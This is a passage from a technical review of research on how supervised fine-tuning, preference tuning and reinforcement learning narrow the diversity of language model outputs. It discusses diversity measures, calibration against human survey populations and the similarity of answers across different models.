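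They tested one rival explanation, that reasoning before answering makes the answers more alike. When they suppressed the Think models' reasoning, variety stayed about the same on most tasks. They report that it didn't recover on any task, but by their own scores it did on summaries of Reddit posts, where the average distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, so some of this variety may have come from errors. Their conclusion is well supported for stories and questions about values, where variety matters more.

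In practice, SFT can also narrow a model more than the ideal case suggests. A dataset often has only one response for each prompt, and the SFT objective is then lowest when the model gives that response a probability of 1. A model that fits such data too closely becomes more certain than the range of good answers justifies. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this risk for small, curated datasets, where models overfit to the dominant patterns and neglect rare ones. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) changed the objective to encourage variety at selected tokens. On eight mathematical benchmarks, responses became significantly more diverse, and the models also did slightly better after subsequent reinforcement learning. Diversity after SFT therefore depends on the training objective as well as the choice of teachers.

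Another comparison with a base model suggests that both SFT and preference tuning contribute to the narrowing. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, sampled ten responses per prompt from each of the four stages of OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Olmo model. Their diversity score fell at every step, from the base model through SFT and DPO to RLVR. The score is low when earlier responses help a separate base model predict the next one. But it can also fall when each response becomes more predictable by itself, even if the responses are no more alike. The decline is therefore weaker evidence of fewer distinct answers than a fall in an effective number would be.

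### Favourites that predate post-training

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models learn the answers they give most often even earlier, in pretraining. They first drew 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests from four models at three stages. The table gives the average similarity between responses to the same request, where 1 means identical in meaning.

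| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Responses were already very alike after SFT, and the researchers call the later increases in similarity modest, though they look larger as a share of the variety that was left. DPO reduced the remaining distance between responses by about a third in both Tulu 3 models (from 0.294 to 0.198 for the 8B model) and by about 15% in the Olmo models. Liu's results for Tulu 3 showed little net loss on factual questions but could not separate DPO from RLVR. In these figures, which measure the two stages separately, almost all of the change on open-ended requests came at DPO.

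The comparison leaves out the base models because they need special prompts to give usable answers, so it cannot show how much variety SFT removed. Fortier and colleagues also chose requests that earlier work had found to produce similar answers, so the high similarity is not typical of all requests.

To investigate what came before SFT, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B themselves on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model to answer in the form "[topic] is a [image]", and none was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. For four of the five, one image was clearly the most common, such as a river for time. The most common image made up 39% of the metaphors on average, although the training data did not favour it.

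Fortier and colleagues next added a single metaphor about each topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the model's most common image, that image's average share rose from 39% to 69%. When it used the sixth most common image, that image's share reached only 1% to 12%. The model did not pick up food images, such as time as a sandwich, at all. They conclude that SFT can amplify images that are already common but not introduce new ones.

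That conclusion is too strong, because the sandwich did become a favourite answer when they repeated it five to seven times. They regard even one copy as a generous test, since models often converge on answers that never occur in their SFT data. But seven copies made up less than 1% of this small dataset, and two teachers with the same habits could repeat a pattern thousands of times in 2.3 million examples. The experiment shows that new favourites are harder to teach than old ones, but narrow SFT data could still create them.

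### Convergence in base models

Base models can also converge without any fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues gave three of them the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and the images varied widely. When they added "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening, Llama's base model produced a river 87% of the time. The base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 produced a thief 85% and 76% of the time. The metaphors converged less on other topics. Across all five topics, the most common image made up an average of 44% of the Llama base model's metaphors, slightly more than the 39% after fine-tuning on the format.

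Yang and colleagues found a similar effect at the level of tokens. Assistants differ most from base models at the start of a response, where the branching factor (the effective number of next tokens) can fall from 12 to 1.2. Giving a base model a short opening in the style of an assistant, such as "Sure", also lowers its branching factor. They suggest that post-training mostly steers a model onto predictable paths it had already learned.

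The prompt itself may also explain the narrowing in these results. Suppose a base model is equally likely to continue an opening line as a poem, a school exercise, a joke or an assistant's reply. If each kind of text has an effective number of 2 and they have no answers in common, the replication principle gives a total of 8. A prompt that makes an assistant's reply certain reduces the total to 2, even though the model's distribution over assistant's replies hasn't changed.

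Part of a base model's variety comes from uncertainty about what kind of text it should produce, which affects every comparison with an assistant. Most users would not miss this variety. On this account, post-training removes some of it just by establishing that the text is an assistant's answer.

The prompt can also widen the range of answers. When Fortier and colleagues put three well-known metaphors before a request for a metaphor about time, Llama's base model answered with a river 82% of the time. With three less conventional metaphors, it answered with a river only 27% of the time, and 71% of its answers were spread across 26 images other than a river or a thief. The base model has learned a strong association between time and rivers, but its answers can look collapsed or varied depending on the examples in the prompt.

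Later training also affects which answer a model gives most often. On three of the five topics, Llama's most common image after fine-tuning on the format differed from its most common one under the assistant-style prompt. For nostalgia, it changed from a time machine to a photograph. Fortier and colleagues suggest that base models have several highly likely answers, and that prompts or training data determine which one appears. This is plausible, but it implies that post-training helps select the answer and does not simply reveal one already fixed by pretraining.

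The evidence is also narrow, since the experiments covered one kind of task and five topics, and the fine-tuning used a single base model. The researchers did not trace the favourites to pretraining data, and their preliminary check found that frequency in that data does not predict them on its own. They also suggest that Qwen3 may converge so easily because recent pretraining data may include conversations with older assistants. If so, "Sure! Happy to help." may bring out patterns that the base model learned from the responses of preference-tuned models.

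### Why amplifying a favourite still counts as narrowing

Supporters of the preference-tuning view can accept most of this. Even if a model has a favourite answer before preference tuning, tuning can still change how often the model gives it, and Hill numbers above order 0 depend on that frequency. Typicality bias, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, even requires existing favourites. In the earlier example of four equally useful answers, the most frequent answer stayed the same, but the order-2 value still fell.

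Pretraining may well explain why the most common metaphor is a river, but it does not explain why Tulu 3's responses became a third less varied at DPO, since the models before and after that step had the same pretraining. To show that preference tuning does not add to the narrowing, researchers would have to find that a preference-tuned model's responses are no more concentrated than those of its own SFT checkpoint. The figures for Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 suggest that they are more concentrated.

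The pretraining claim matters more for choosing a remedy. If a base model's answers converge as soon as it responds like an assistant, skipping preference tuning would restore only part of the variety, and broader SFT data might not restore the rest.

### Whether context can bring the other answers back

An effective number near 1 on a neutral prompt could mean that a model has lost its other answers, or that it gives them only when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, investigated these two possibilities with 2,953 everyday questions. Each question had two reasonable answers that reflected opposite cultural values, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. They trained models towards one side, then used held-out questions to test which answer a model preferred by default and whether it could follow an instruction to answer from either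 side, an ability they call steerability.

Both SFT and preference tuning could make the trained side dominant. After SFT, that side was Llama 3.1's more likely answer by default on essentially all the questions. With RLHF, the result depended on β, the weight of the KL penalty. The trained side was more likely on 52% of questions with β at 0.2 and on 90% with β at 0.02. At the weakest penalty, it was more likely on 93% of questions even when only 75% of the preference labels favoured it. These figures do not measure how much repeated answers to one question vary, but they suggest that a one-sided training signal matters more than the choice between SFT and preference tuning.

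In these tests, heavy training on one side changed the default and also reduced steerability. Llama could follow instructions towards both sides on 88% of the multiple-choice questions before SFT, but on only 0.9% afterwards. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini stayed above 80% when the penalty was strong (β at 2) and fell below 25% when it was weak (β at 0.05).

The loss was much smaller when models answered in their own words. A judge model rated how far each answer supported the requested side, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. On requests for the side opposed to its training, Llama's average rating fell from 6.28 before SFT to 5.12 afterwards. It could still argue for a view that it almost never selected in the multiple-choice format.

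Dierking and colleagues restored most of the narrowed Llama models' steerability by training them only to recognise which answer expressed a given view. Steerability on the multiple-choice questions rose to 95%, while the models' default answers stayed on the originally trained side for 90% of questions. The recognition questions used wording similar to the steering instructions, which may have helped. Even so, the quick recovery suggests that the models had kept most of what they needed to give the other answers.

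For ordinary assistants, whose training is much less one-sided, context can probably bring back many of the answers that a neutral prompt no longer produces. This is consistent with the gains described earlier from asking for several jokes at once. But most people ask for one joke, and users who don't know other answers exist have no reason to request them.

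## The view that most lost responses were poor ones

A base model asked to write a function may produce working code, code that crashes, or the opening of a programming tutorial. If its failures all differ, they make the model look very diverse. Some researchers therefore argue that much of the variety lost in post-training was not worth having, and that a fair count should include only acceptable responses. They accept that tuned models repeat themselves, but claim that repeated sampling from a tuned model still yields more usable alternatives than sampling from a base model.

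A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a base model and a tuned model each give 20 responses to one prompt. The base model gives 15 invalid responses, all different, and 5 valid ones, which fall into four types with counts of 2, 1, 1 and 1. The tuned model gives 20 valid responses, which fall into six types with counts of 10, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1.

| Measure | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
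| Types among all responses | 19 | 6 |
| Types among valid responses | 4 | 6 |
| Hill number of order 2, all responses | 18.18 | 3.17 |
| Hill number of order 2, valid responses | 3.57 | 3.17 |

Counting every type would show a loss of two thirds, while counting only valid types would show a gain of half. The tuned model's valid responses are slightly more repetitive than the base model's, as the last row shows, but they include more types because there are four times as many of them.

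### Testing programs by running them

The main evidence for this view comes from *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, which had models write programs, since a computer can check these without any judgement of taste. The researchers adapted 108 competition problems by removing the task, leaving a description of the input, an example and a function name. A model could then write any function that accepted such input. A program counted as valid if it ran without error and returned a value on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on all the tests.

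Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. The models came from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families and included versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The researchers also collected stories for 100 creative writing prompts and used a language model to judge their quality. Every kind of post-trained model produced more diversity among acceptable outputs than base models did. The table compares later stages with SFT using effect sizes (differences measured in standard deviations). By convention, an effect size above 0.8 is large.

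| Stage compared with SFT | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.39 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.49 | 2.76 |
| Both groups together | 0.77 | 1.54 |

When the researchers compared only the valid programs, the result reversed. The preference-tuned models' programs duplicated one another more than the SFT models' did, with an effect size of −1.31. As in the 20-response example, the gain came from producing more valid programs.

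The results for programs are weaker evidence about preference tuning than they appear. DPO alone produced no significant gain. The paper counts both DPO and reinforcement learning as preference tuning. Because it avoids pairing Tulu models with Meta's own, its comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning can only involve Tulu 3, where RLVR follows DPO. The RLVR models did not differ significantly from their DPO checkpoints, so DPO may have produced much of their gain. If so, it did much less for the older Tulu 2 models.

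The scoring rule for programs is also odd. It gives the share of pairs that count as different, treating two invalid programs as alike but a valid program and an invalid one as different. Ten failures and ten copies of one valid program would therefore score 0.53, while twenty copies of that valid program would score 0. When few programs are valid, producing more valid ones can raise the score even if they are all identical. A plain count of valid types, which the paper also defines, avoids this problem.

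Such a count depends on how many responses the researchers draw. Let P be the chance that a response is valid, and q_c the share of valid responses that belong to type c. The chance that type c never appears in K responses is (1 − P q_c)^K, so the expected number of valid types is

Σ [1 − (1 − P q_c)^K]

Suppose a base model gives a valid response a quarter of the time, with its valid responses spread evenly over 20 types, while a tuned model always gives a valid response, with types distributed according to the six shares from the earlier example. With 20 responses, the expected number of valid types is 4.4 for the base model and 5.0 for the tuned one. With 200 responses, the numbers are 18.4 and 6.0. A tuned model can therefore produce more valid types than a base model in 32 samples but fewer in several hundred. The base model's advantage is only useful to someone who can draw that many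 responses and has a way to discard the invalid ones.

### How much of the loss was variety among errors

Karouzos and colleagues measured the role of errors more directly. On six benchmarks with automatic checks, they calculated the average distance in meaning among all 16 responses to a prompt, then among only the correct ones. If post-training had removed only errors, the distance between correct responses would not have changed. The table gives their reported share of the diversity loss that remained among correct responses.

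| Benchmark | What counts as correct | Share that persisted |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following checkable instructions about format | 83% |
| GSM8K and two parts of MATH | the right final answer | 57–64% |
| MBPP | a program that passes its tests | 38% |
| HumanEval | a program that passes its tests | under 10% |

On IFEval and mathematics, most of the loss was real narrowing among correct responses. Support for the view that most lost responses were poor ones depends on the two programming benchmarks, and neither figure is very reliable. For MBPP, the averages in the paper's appendix imply that narrowing among correct responses made up a higher share of the loss. Between the base model and the finished Think model, the average distance fell by 0.202 among all programs and by 0.132 among correct ones, a share of 65%. For the finished Instruct model, the share is 62%.

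The HumanEval figure has a different weakness. The base model solved only 14% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, and measuring distance requires at least two correct programs for a problem. The base model's average therefore comes from few problems, probably easy ones with less room for variety.

These shares cover all of post-training, but the appendix also has figures from immediately before and after DPO. In the Instruct line, DPO reduced the distance between correct answers by 39% on algebra and 41% on geometry. Accuracy also fell, from 56% to 51% on algebra and from 26% to 23% on geometry. Removing errors cannot explain the reduced distance, because the model made more errors after DPO. But on the easier problems in GSM8K, DPO increased the distance between Instruct's correct answers by 40%, and in the Think line it hardly changed the distance on algebra or geometry.

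For a user who only wants the right answer, the narrowing may still be worthwhile. On GSM8K, the base model's first answer was right 56% of the time. Taking the most common of its 16 answers raised this to 80%, because its errors were scattered. The finished Think model's first answer was already right 93% of the time, and the same procedure added only 0.4 points.

### Narrowing among equally rewarded answers

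If quality control explained the narrowing, training should not narrow a model's choice among answers that are all correct and all earn the same reward. RLVR is not preference tuning, but it can be used to test this. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of problems with several correct solutions. The tasks include colouring a graph so that neighbouring nodes have different colours, reaching a target number by arithmetic and choosing ingredients under dietary limits. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is, so nobody has to judge whether two answers are the same.

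One of their measures is the expected number of distinct correct solutions in K responses, which is the sum given earlier, minus the chance that at least one response is correct. This equals the expected number of distinct correct solutions beyond the first. The measure is easy to interpret, but it tends to rise when a model becomes more accurate, even if the model's correct answers are no more varied.

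Their main measure avoids this by using only correct responses. It is the chance that two correct responses give different solutions (the Gini–Simpson index), which converts to a Hill number of order 2. They estimate it by comparing every pair of these responses, without pairing any response with itself.

This method changes the estimate greatly when few responses are valid. In the 20-response example, 1 of the base model's 10 valid pairs matches, compared with 53 of the tuned model's 190. The effective numbers are therefore 10 and 3.58, where the simple formula gave 3.57 and 3.17. The simple formula cannot give more than 5 for five responses, so it greatly understates the difference between the models. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, a problem that affects every study that filters out most of a base model's output.

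RLVR reduced diversity among correct solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three training methods and five kinds of problem on a 3-billion-parameter model. When writing Python functions, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it did so for as few as 22.

d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute this to feedback in training. The model learns from its own samples, so a solution with a small early lead appears more often, receives more reinforcement and becomes more common still. The exact optimum described earlier would keep the relative shares of equally rewarded answers, but this kind of training does not reach it.

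Finished commercial models can be even less varied. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph problems eight times each, all correctly, but its eight answers contained only 1.16 distinct colourings per problem on average. This can't be attributed to RLVR alone, because such models go through many kinds of training.

Accuracy did not require this narrowing. The researchers stored one example of each correct solution the model found during training, then trained the model equally on all the stored solutions. In their smallest model, the best version of this method nearly doubled both the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts and the effective number of correct solutions, compared with a standard RLVR method. This result counts against the assumption that a model has to give up good alternatives to become more reliable, although preference tuning, where exact ties in reward are rarer,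 might behave differently.

The extra solutions may not be worth having, since someone who needs a graph coloured usually needs only one colouring. D'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge that a count of solutions does not measure their value, but they found one practical benefit. When they withdrew a colour or an ingredient after a model had given eight answers, models with more varied answers were more likely to have one that still worked.

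### Stories and opinions have no neutral test

Stories have no objective test comparable to checking whether a program runs, so *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* used GPT-4.1 mini to score the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. For each pair, the researchers multiplied the two quality scores by the pair's dissimilarity.

The conclusion about stories depends entirely on those quality scores. Preference-tuned models were less diverse than SFT models before the weighting (effect size −2.39) and more diverse after it (1.54). Because the measure multiplies two quality scores, raising every story's score from 0.5 to 0.8 would make it 2.56 times as large without any change in how the stories differed.

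GPT-4.1 mini is itself a finished assistant, so its scores may favour the same qualities that preference tuning rewards. Suppose raters dislike stories with unresolved endings and the judge gives such stories low scores. Tuning would make those stories rare, but the filtered measure would show little or no loss, even if many readers enjoy them. In the extreme case, where the filter accepts exactly what the reward favours, tuning could never remove a response that the filter counted as good. The study does not establish how closely the judge's scores match the reward, so it is unclear how much this matters, but the possibility makes the story result much less convincing than the one for programs.

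Karouzos and colleagues used the same judge for creative and value-laden tasks, but they treat its verdicts as supplementary because such judges have known limits. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, the average distance between responses was 78% lower for the finished Think model than for the base model. The judge preferred the Think model's answers 94% of the time. These results could equally occur if the model lost only bad answers or if it lost some reasonable but unpopular opinions too.

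The right filter also depends on the request. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) divides requests into eight types and specifies what counts as a meaningful difference for each. A factual question with one right answer allows none, a mathematics problem allows different methods, and a request for a story allows different plots or settings. The case for filtering is clearest for factual questions. When given general prompts for diversity, models gave about two different answers on average to questions with only one correct answer.

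People also agree less about creative work. Eleven annotators, given no guidance about the type of task, judged whether pairs of responses were meaningfully different. They agreed 99% of the time on questions with a single answer and 74% of the time on creative writing. They were judging difference, not quality, but there is little reason to expect more agreement about quality.

Jain and colleagues found that the apparent loss of quality from increasing variety also depends on the measures. They used prompts to make finished models' responses more varied, then scored the results in two ways. When they used a reward model to measure quality and vocabulary to measure diversity, more variety seemed to lower quality considerably. But GPT-4o's responses became more varied with almost no loss of quality when they scored quality with a checklist written for each prompt and diversity by counting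 meaningful differences. This fits the suspicion that reward models give lower scores to acceptable variety, but doesn't prove it, because both measures changed at once.

### Several answers in one response

Another reason a fall in distinct responses might do little harm is that a tuned model may put into one response what a base model spreads over several. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended questions from online forums. They drew five responses to each question.

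On the controversial questions, the base model usually answered either yes or no. The chat model usually presented both sides, and did so more consistently. If a base model answers yes three times and no twice, its Hill number of order 2 is 1.92. A chat model that gives both sides all five times has a Hill number of 1, although each user sees more views than the base model would give them. In the terms of the paper's title, this is a change from distributional pluralism, a range of views across responses, to Overton pluralism, a range of reasonable views within one response. A measure that counts claims, such as Wright and colleagues', can detect both kinds of pluralism.

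Lake and colleagues also looked for useful information that the chat model had dropped. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base response was and how much of its content a chat response covered. Base responses with a lot of uncovered content tended to be unhelpful. They conclude that quality control and the merging of information largely explain the apparent loss of diversity. The earlier worry about shared taste also applies to GPT-4's helpfulness ratings, and most of the study's comparisons use one small model family. Like other comparisons of a base model with a finished assistant, it cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning.

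Their figures suggest that some of the narrowing was avoidable. When they added a few example answers to the base model's prompt, its helpfulness on the controversial questions rose from 2.21 to 4.00 out of 5, compared with 4.78 for the chat model. The average overlap in vocabulary between its responses rose from 0.17 to 0.23, compared with the chat model's 0.36. The prompt therefore produced about 70% of the chat model's gain in helpfulness with about a third of the increase in overlap. Part of the remaining gap in overlap may come from length, since the chat model's answers were twice as long and longer answers tend to share more words.

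Merging also works only for some requests. A model can list several gifts or explain two sides of a dispute in one answer, but someone who asks for a bedtime story wants one story. That story does not contain the alternatives, so the user misses them if the model writes nearly the same story the next night.

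## The view that diversity should match a reference population

Some researchers judge a model's diversity against a reference population, usually the people whose answers it should represent. If a model has to answer as a town's voters would, and the voters split evenly between three positions, then its effective number of answers should be 3. That number would be too low if the voters split evenly between eight positions, and too high if nearly all of them agreed. On this view, preference tuning does harm only if it moves a model further from the reference, and it could help a model that was too varied to begin with.

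### The collision ratio

Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability C, its chance of giving two matching responses, by the population's:

R = C(model) / C(population) = D(population) / D(model)

where D is the Hill number of order 2. They call a model calibrated if R is 1, mode-collapsed if R is above 1, and over-dispersed if R is below 1. At R = 0.5, for instance, the model has twice as many effective choices as the population.

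Suppose people recommend four pets in shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, while a model recommends them in shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The collision probabilities are 0.30 for the people and 0.42 for the model, so R is 1.4. The model's 2.38 effective choices looked low in the earlier example only because four pets were available. That number is 29% below the people's 3.33.

### What instruct models look like beside people

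The main comparison used two American opinion surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, and the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Skobelev and colleagues grouped the respondents by characteristics such as age, sex and education. Each prompt told a model to answer as a member of one group and gave it a survey question with lettered options. The researchers read the model's probability for each letter directly, so the model's collision probability had no sampling error. For the people, they counted how often two different members of a group had given the same answer. They used only question-group combinations with at least 60 respondents, which left 18,270 for the General Social Survey and about 8,000 for each of the other two.

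The table gives the median collision ratio for each model before any fine-tuning on survey answers.

| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Three of the four models typically had between a third and two thirds of the effective choices of the people they were imitating. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on real respondents' answers. About 3,000 answers were enough to bring every median ratio of model to human effective choices within 10% of 1. With all the training data, the medians were between 0.99 and 1.02, or between 1.01 and 1.05 against respondents whose answers the models had not trained on. Fine-tuning on very small datasets could move the ratio further from 1,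 as when Qwen3.5 2B went from 0.99 to 2.22 on the General Social Survey before returning close to 1.

All four were instruct models from the start, and Skobelev and colleagues did not test their base versions or separate the stages of post-training. The high starting ratios could therefore come from SFT, preference tuning or the unfamiliar task of answering as someone else. Whatever the cause, the experiment shows that a narrow model can learn a population's variety from examples.

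Behavioural experiments give similar results. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), the general-purpose models among the top performers reproduced only 53% to 70% of the standard deviation of human responses, compared with 93% for Centaur-70B, a model specialised in human behaviour. But standard deviation measures spread along a scale, not the number of distinct answers. A population split evenly between the two ends of a scale has a large standard deviation but an effective number of only 2.

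### Programs, and whether a model can be too varied

The evidence that some instruct models are too varied comes from CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems. Two complete programs almost never match exactly, so Skobelev and colleagues scored their similarity from 0 to 1. The score depends on how many edits would turn one program's structure into the other's, ignoring comments, layout and variable names. The resulting measure is related to the Hill number of order 2 but is weighted by similarity. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem.

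After fine-tuning on human solutions, the median ratios moved closer to 1 from both sides. On the same problems, the two Gemma models went from 1.04 and 1.64 to 0.97 each, and the two Qwen models went from 0.74 and 0.84 to 0.92 and 1.00.

The low starting ratios are weaker evidence of excess variety than they seem. Every human program in the reference had passed the contest's tests, but a model's program only had to be valid Python, and only 43% of one Qwen model's programs and 14% of the other's were. Some of the Qwen models' variety could therefore come from wrong programs, a problem that also affects comparisons with base models. The reference also kept successive accepted revisions by the same programmer, which probably made the human programs look more alike than independent solutions would. Both problems lower R. In the surveys, which have neither problem, no starting median was below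 0.99.

### Why fine-tuning can miss in either direction

Excess variety is certainly possible in principle. Imagine training many copies of a model on different samples from the same population. Let p be the population's distribution over next tokens in a given context, and b the difference between the copies' average distribution and p. The average collision ratio is then

1 + (variance + Σ b_i² + 2 Σ p_i b_i) / C(p)

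where the variance is the sum, over tokens, of how much the copies' probabilities vary. The first two terms in the bracket are never negative, so they can only raise the ratio. The last can have either sign.

If the population splits 50 to 50 and the copies split 70 to 30 or 30 to 70 equally often, their average matches the population exactly. But each copy has a collision probability of 0.58, compared with the population's 0.50, so R is 1.16. If the population splits 80 to 20 and every copy splits 50 to 50, the last term is negative and R is 0.74. Random error thus tends to make a model's answers less varied, while a model that has not yet learned which answers the population favours can be too varied.

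Skobelev and colleagues checked this with two artificial languages with known probabilities. For each language, they trained 10,000 small models, 100 at each of 100 dataset sizes. Models that started from random weights were too varied with the smallest datasets and too concentrated with most of the larger ones. The researchers first trained other models to favour 32 common tokens. After fine-tuning on 500 sequences, samples from these models collided about 4.5 times as often as samples from the language itself. For both languages, the models' collision rate approached the language's own with enough data.

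In the survey results, training on answers from thousands of respondents increased variety in three of the four models. This fits the earlier point that SFT makes a model about as varied as its examples.

### How much a close fit guarantees

The researchers also prove that a model close enough to the population must have roughly the same variety of answers as the population. They measure closeness by the KL divergence from the population's distribution p to the model's distribution q, which SFT on the population's answers reduces.

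- A match is an event for a random pair of responses, so the gap between C(p) and C(q) cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions over pairs, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event.
- Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits this distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions over pairs. For independent responses, that divergence is twice the divergence for one response, so the gap is at most √KL.
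- Replacing C with 1/D and rearranging gives D(q) ≥ D(p) / (1 + D(p) √KL).

The guarantee is weak when the population is diverse. If the population has 10 effective answers and the divergence is 0.01 nats, which is a very close fit, the square root of the divergence is 0.1 and the lower limit is 10 / (1 + 10 × 0.1) = 5. The theorem therefore cannot rule out a loss of half the effective number.

The real loss is usually smaller. If the ten answers are equally common, a divergence of 0.01 can raise one of them from 10% to about 14.8% and lower the others equally, which leaves 9.75 effective answers. The loss is larger when one answer is already much more common than the others. If that answer has a share of 32% and the rest are all very rare, the same divergence can raise its share to 38%, which reduces the effective number from 10 to 6.8. In a check on 150,000 contexts from one artificial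 language, the median error was 14% of what a tighter version of the theorem allowed.

Long responses weaken the guarantee further because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token response has a total divergence of 1 nat, and the theorem no longer constrains the collision probability. The theorem is therefore informative for one-letter survey answers but nearly useless for stories.

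Preference tuning lacks even this guarantee, because its ideal result need not resemble the population. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, the optimum recommended the cat 58 times as often as the goldfish. If people's own recommendations split 60 to 40 between the two, R is 1.86. More preference data would not reduce it. Skobelev and colleagues distinguish this gap, which comes from the objective, from the error caused by limited data and imperfect training, but they did not measure either in a preference-tuned model.

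### Equal numbers can hide different answers

A ratio of 1 means that two distributions are equally varied, not that they contain the same answers. If 60% of people recommend cats and 40% recommend goldfish, while a model recommends hamsters 60% of the time and canaries 40% of the time, R is 1 even though the two distributions have no answers in common.

Qwen3.5 2B was the one model in the surveys that seemed calibrated from the start. Its median ratios were between 0.99 and 1.10, but its median total variation distance from the human answers was at least 0.318 on every survey, which means that typically nearly a third or more of its probability was on the wrong options. Fine-tuning on all the data reduced the median distances for all four models to between 0.06 and 0.11, so in these experiments the answers improved along with their variety. A study that reported only R would have missed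 Qwen's improvement.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for representing disagreement, warns that a model can match a population's overall distribution of answers while misrepresenting particular groups within it. If half of a population favours a policy by 90 to 10 and the other half opposes it by 90 to 10, a model that splits 50 to 50 for everyone matches the total but neither half. Comparing answers within demographic groups, as Skobelev and colleagues did, reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because each group has its own divisions.

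### Which population to match

Choosing the reference population is harder than computing the ratio. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines distributional pluralism as calibration to a population's answers, and asks whose answers a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match. It also notes that random variation is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. A calibrated model gives a view held by 2% of people only 2% of the time, so most users would never see it.

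Whether a model should be calibrated depends on what it is used for. In the study by Lake and colleagues, the Llama 2 chat model presented both sides of controversial questions. Against a population evenly divided between yes and no, it would have an R of 2. That would be a serious fault in a simulated opinion poll, but someone who wants to understand the dispute may well prefer this model to a calibrated one that picks a side at random.

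*The One-Word Census* includes a case where matching people would clearly be a mistake. When asked to name a country, 66% of the people in its human reference said the United States, because they were American students, surveyed around 2004. The 105 language models named it in 2 of 820 answers and otherwise chose a range of countries, such as Japan, France and Canada. A model calibrated to those students would be less varied and probably less useful to anyone who isn't American. Wright and colleagues avoided choosing a group of people by comparing models with web search results, but that makes the web's biases part of the standard.

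The conclusion can change with the baseline too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that estimates of excess agreement between models can almost disappear, depending on what the analyst treats as independent behaviour and which models and questions they include. The simplest baseline assumes that two models with 90% accuracy are right or wrong independently on every question, so they should both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. But if four fifths of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each has an independent 50% chance of being right on the rest, they would both be right or both be wrong on 90% of questions. An analyst who ignored difficulty would take the extra 8 points as evidence of a connection between the models.

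### Drawing on several models

One objection to all these measurements is that people can use different models. If the most common answer differs from model to model, users as a whole could still receive plenty of variety. Testing this requires measuring the effective number of answers both for each model separately (within-model diversity) and for several models' responses combined (pooled diversity).

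If two models each give two equally common answers, each has an effective number of 2. If they have no answers in common, the pool contains four equally common answers and its effective number is 4. If they give the same answers, it is still 2. Ecologists make the same comparison between plots in a forest. The pooled Hill number equals the within-plot number multiplied by a between-plot number (*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, 2019). With N plots, the between-plot number ranges from 1 if the plots are identical to N if they have no species in common (*Extending species-area relationships (SAR) to diversity-area relationships (DAR)*, 2017). For the two models, it is 2 if their answers are entirely different and 1 if they are the same.

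At order 2 there is a direct link to collision probability. If M models contribute equally, the pool's collision probability is

C(pooled) = C(within)/M + (1 − 1/M) C(between)

where C(within) is the average chance that two responses from the same model match, and C(between) the average chance for two responses from different models. As M grows, the first term shrinks to nothing. Agreement between models therefore sets a ceiling on what a user can gain by adding more of them. If C(within) is 0.5 and C(between) is 0.25, two models have a pooled effective number of 2.67, ten have 3.64, and no number of similar models can exceed 4.

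### The Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on this question. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that real users sent to a chatbot, and selected 100 for the main experiment, in which each model answered every request 50 times. The study covered more than 70 models and reports 25 in detail. The researchers scored pairs of responses for similarity in meaning, with a maximum score of 1.

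Within a single model, the average similarity between responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models reached 0.82, although they come from separate companies. The researchers also found that the 50 most similar responses to each request came from about eight models on average. If the models were completely distinct, all 50 would have come from one model. The researchers conclude that combining models may not produce real diversity.

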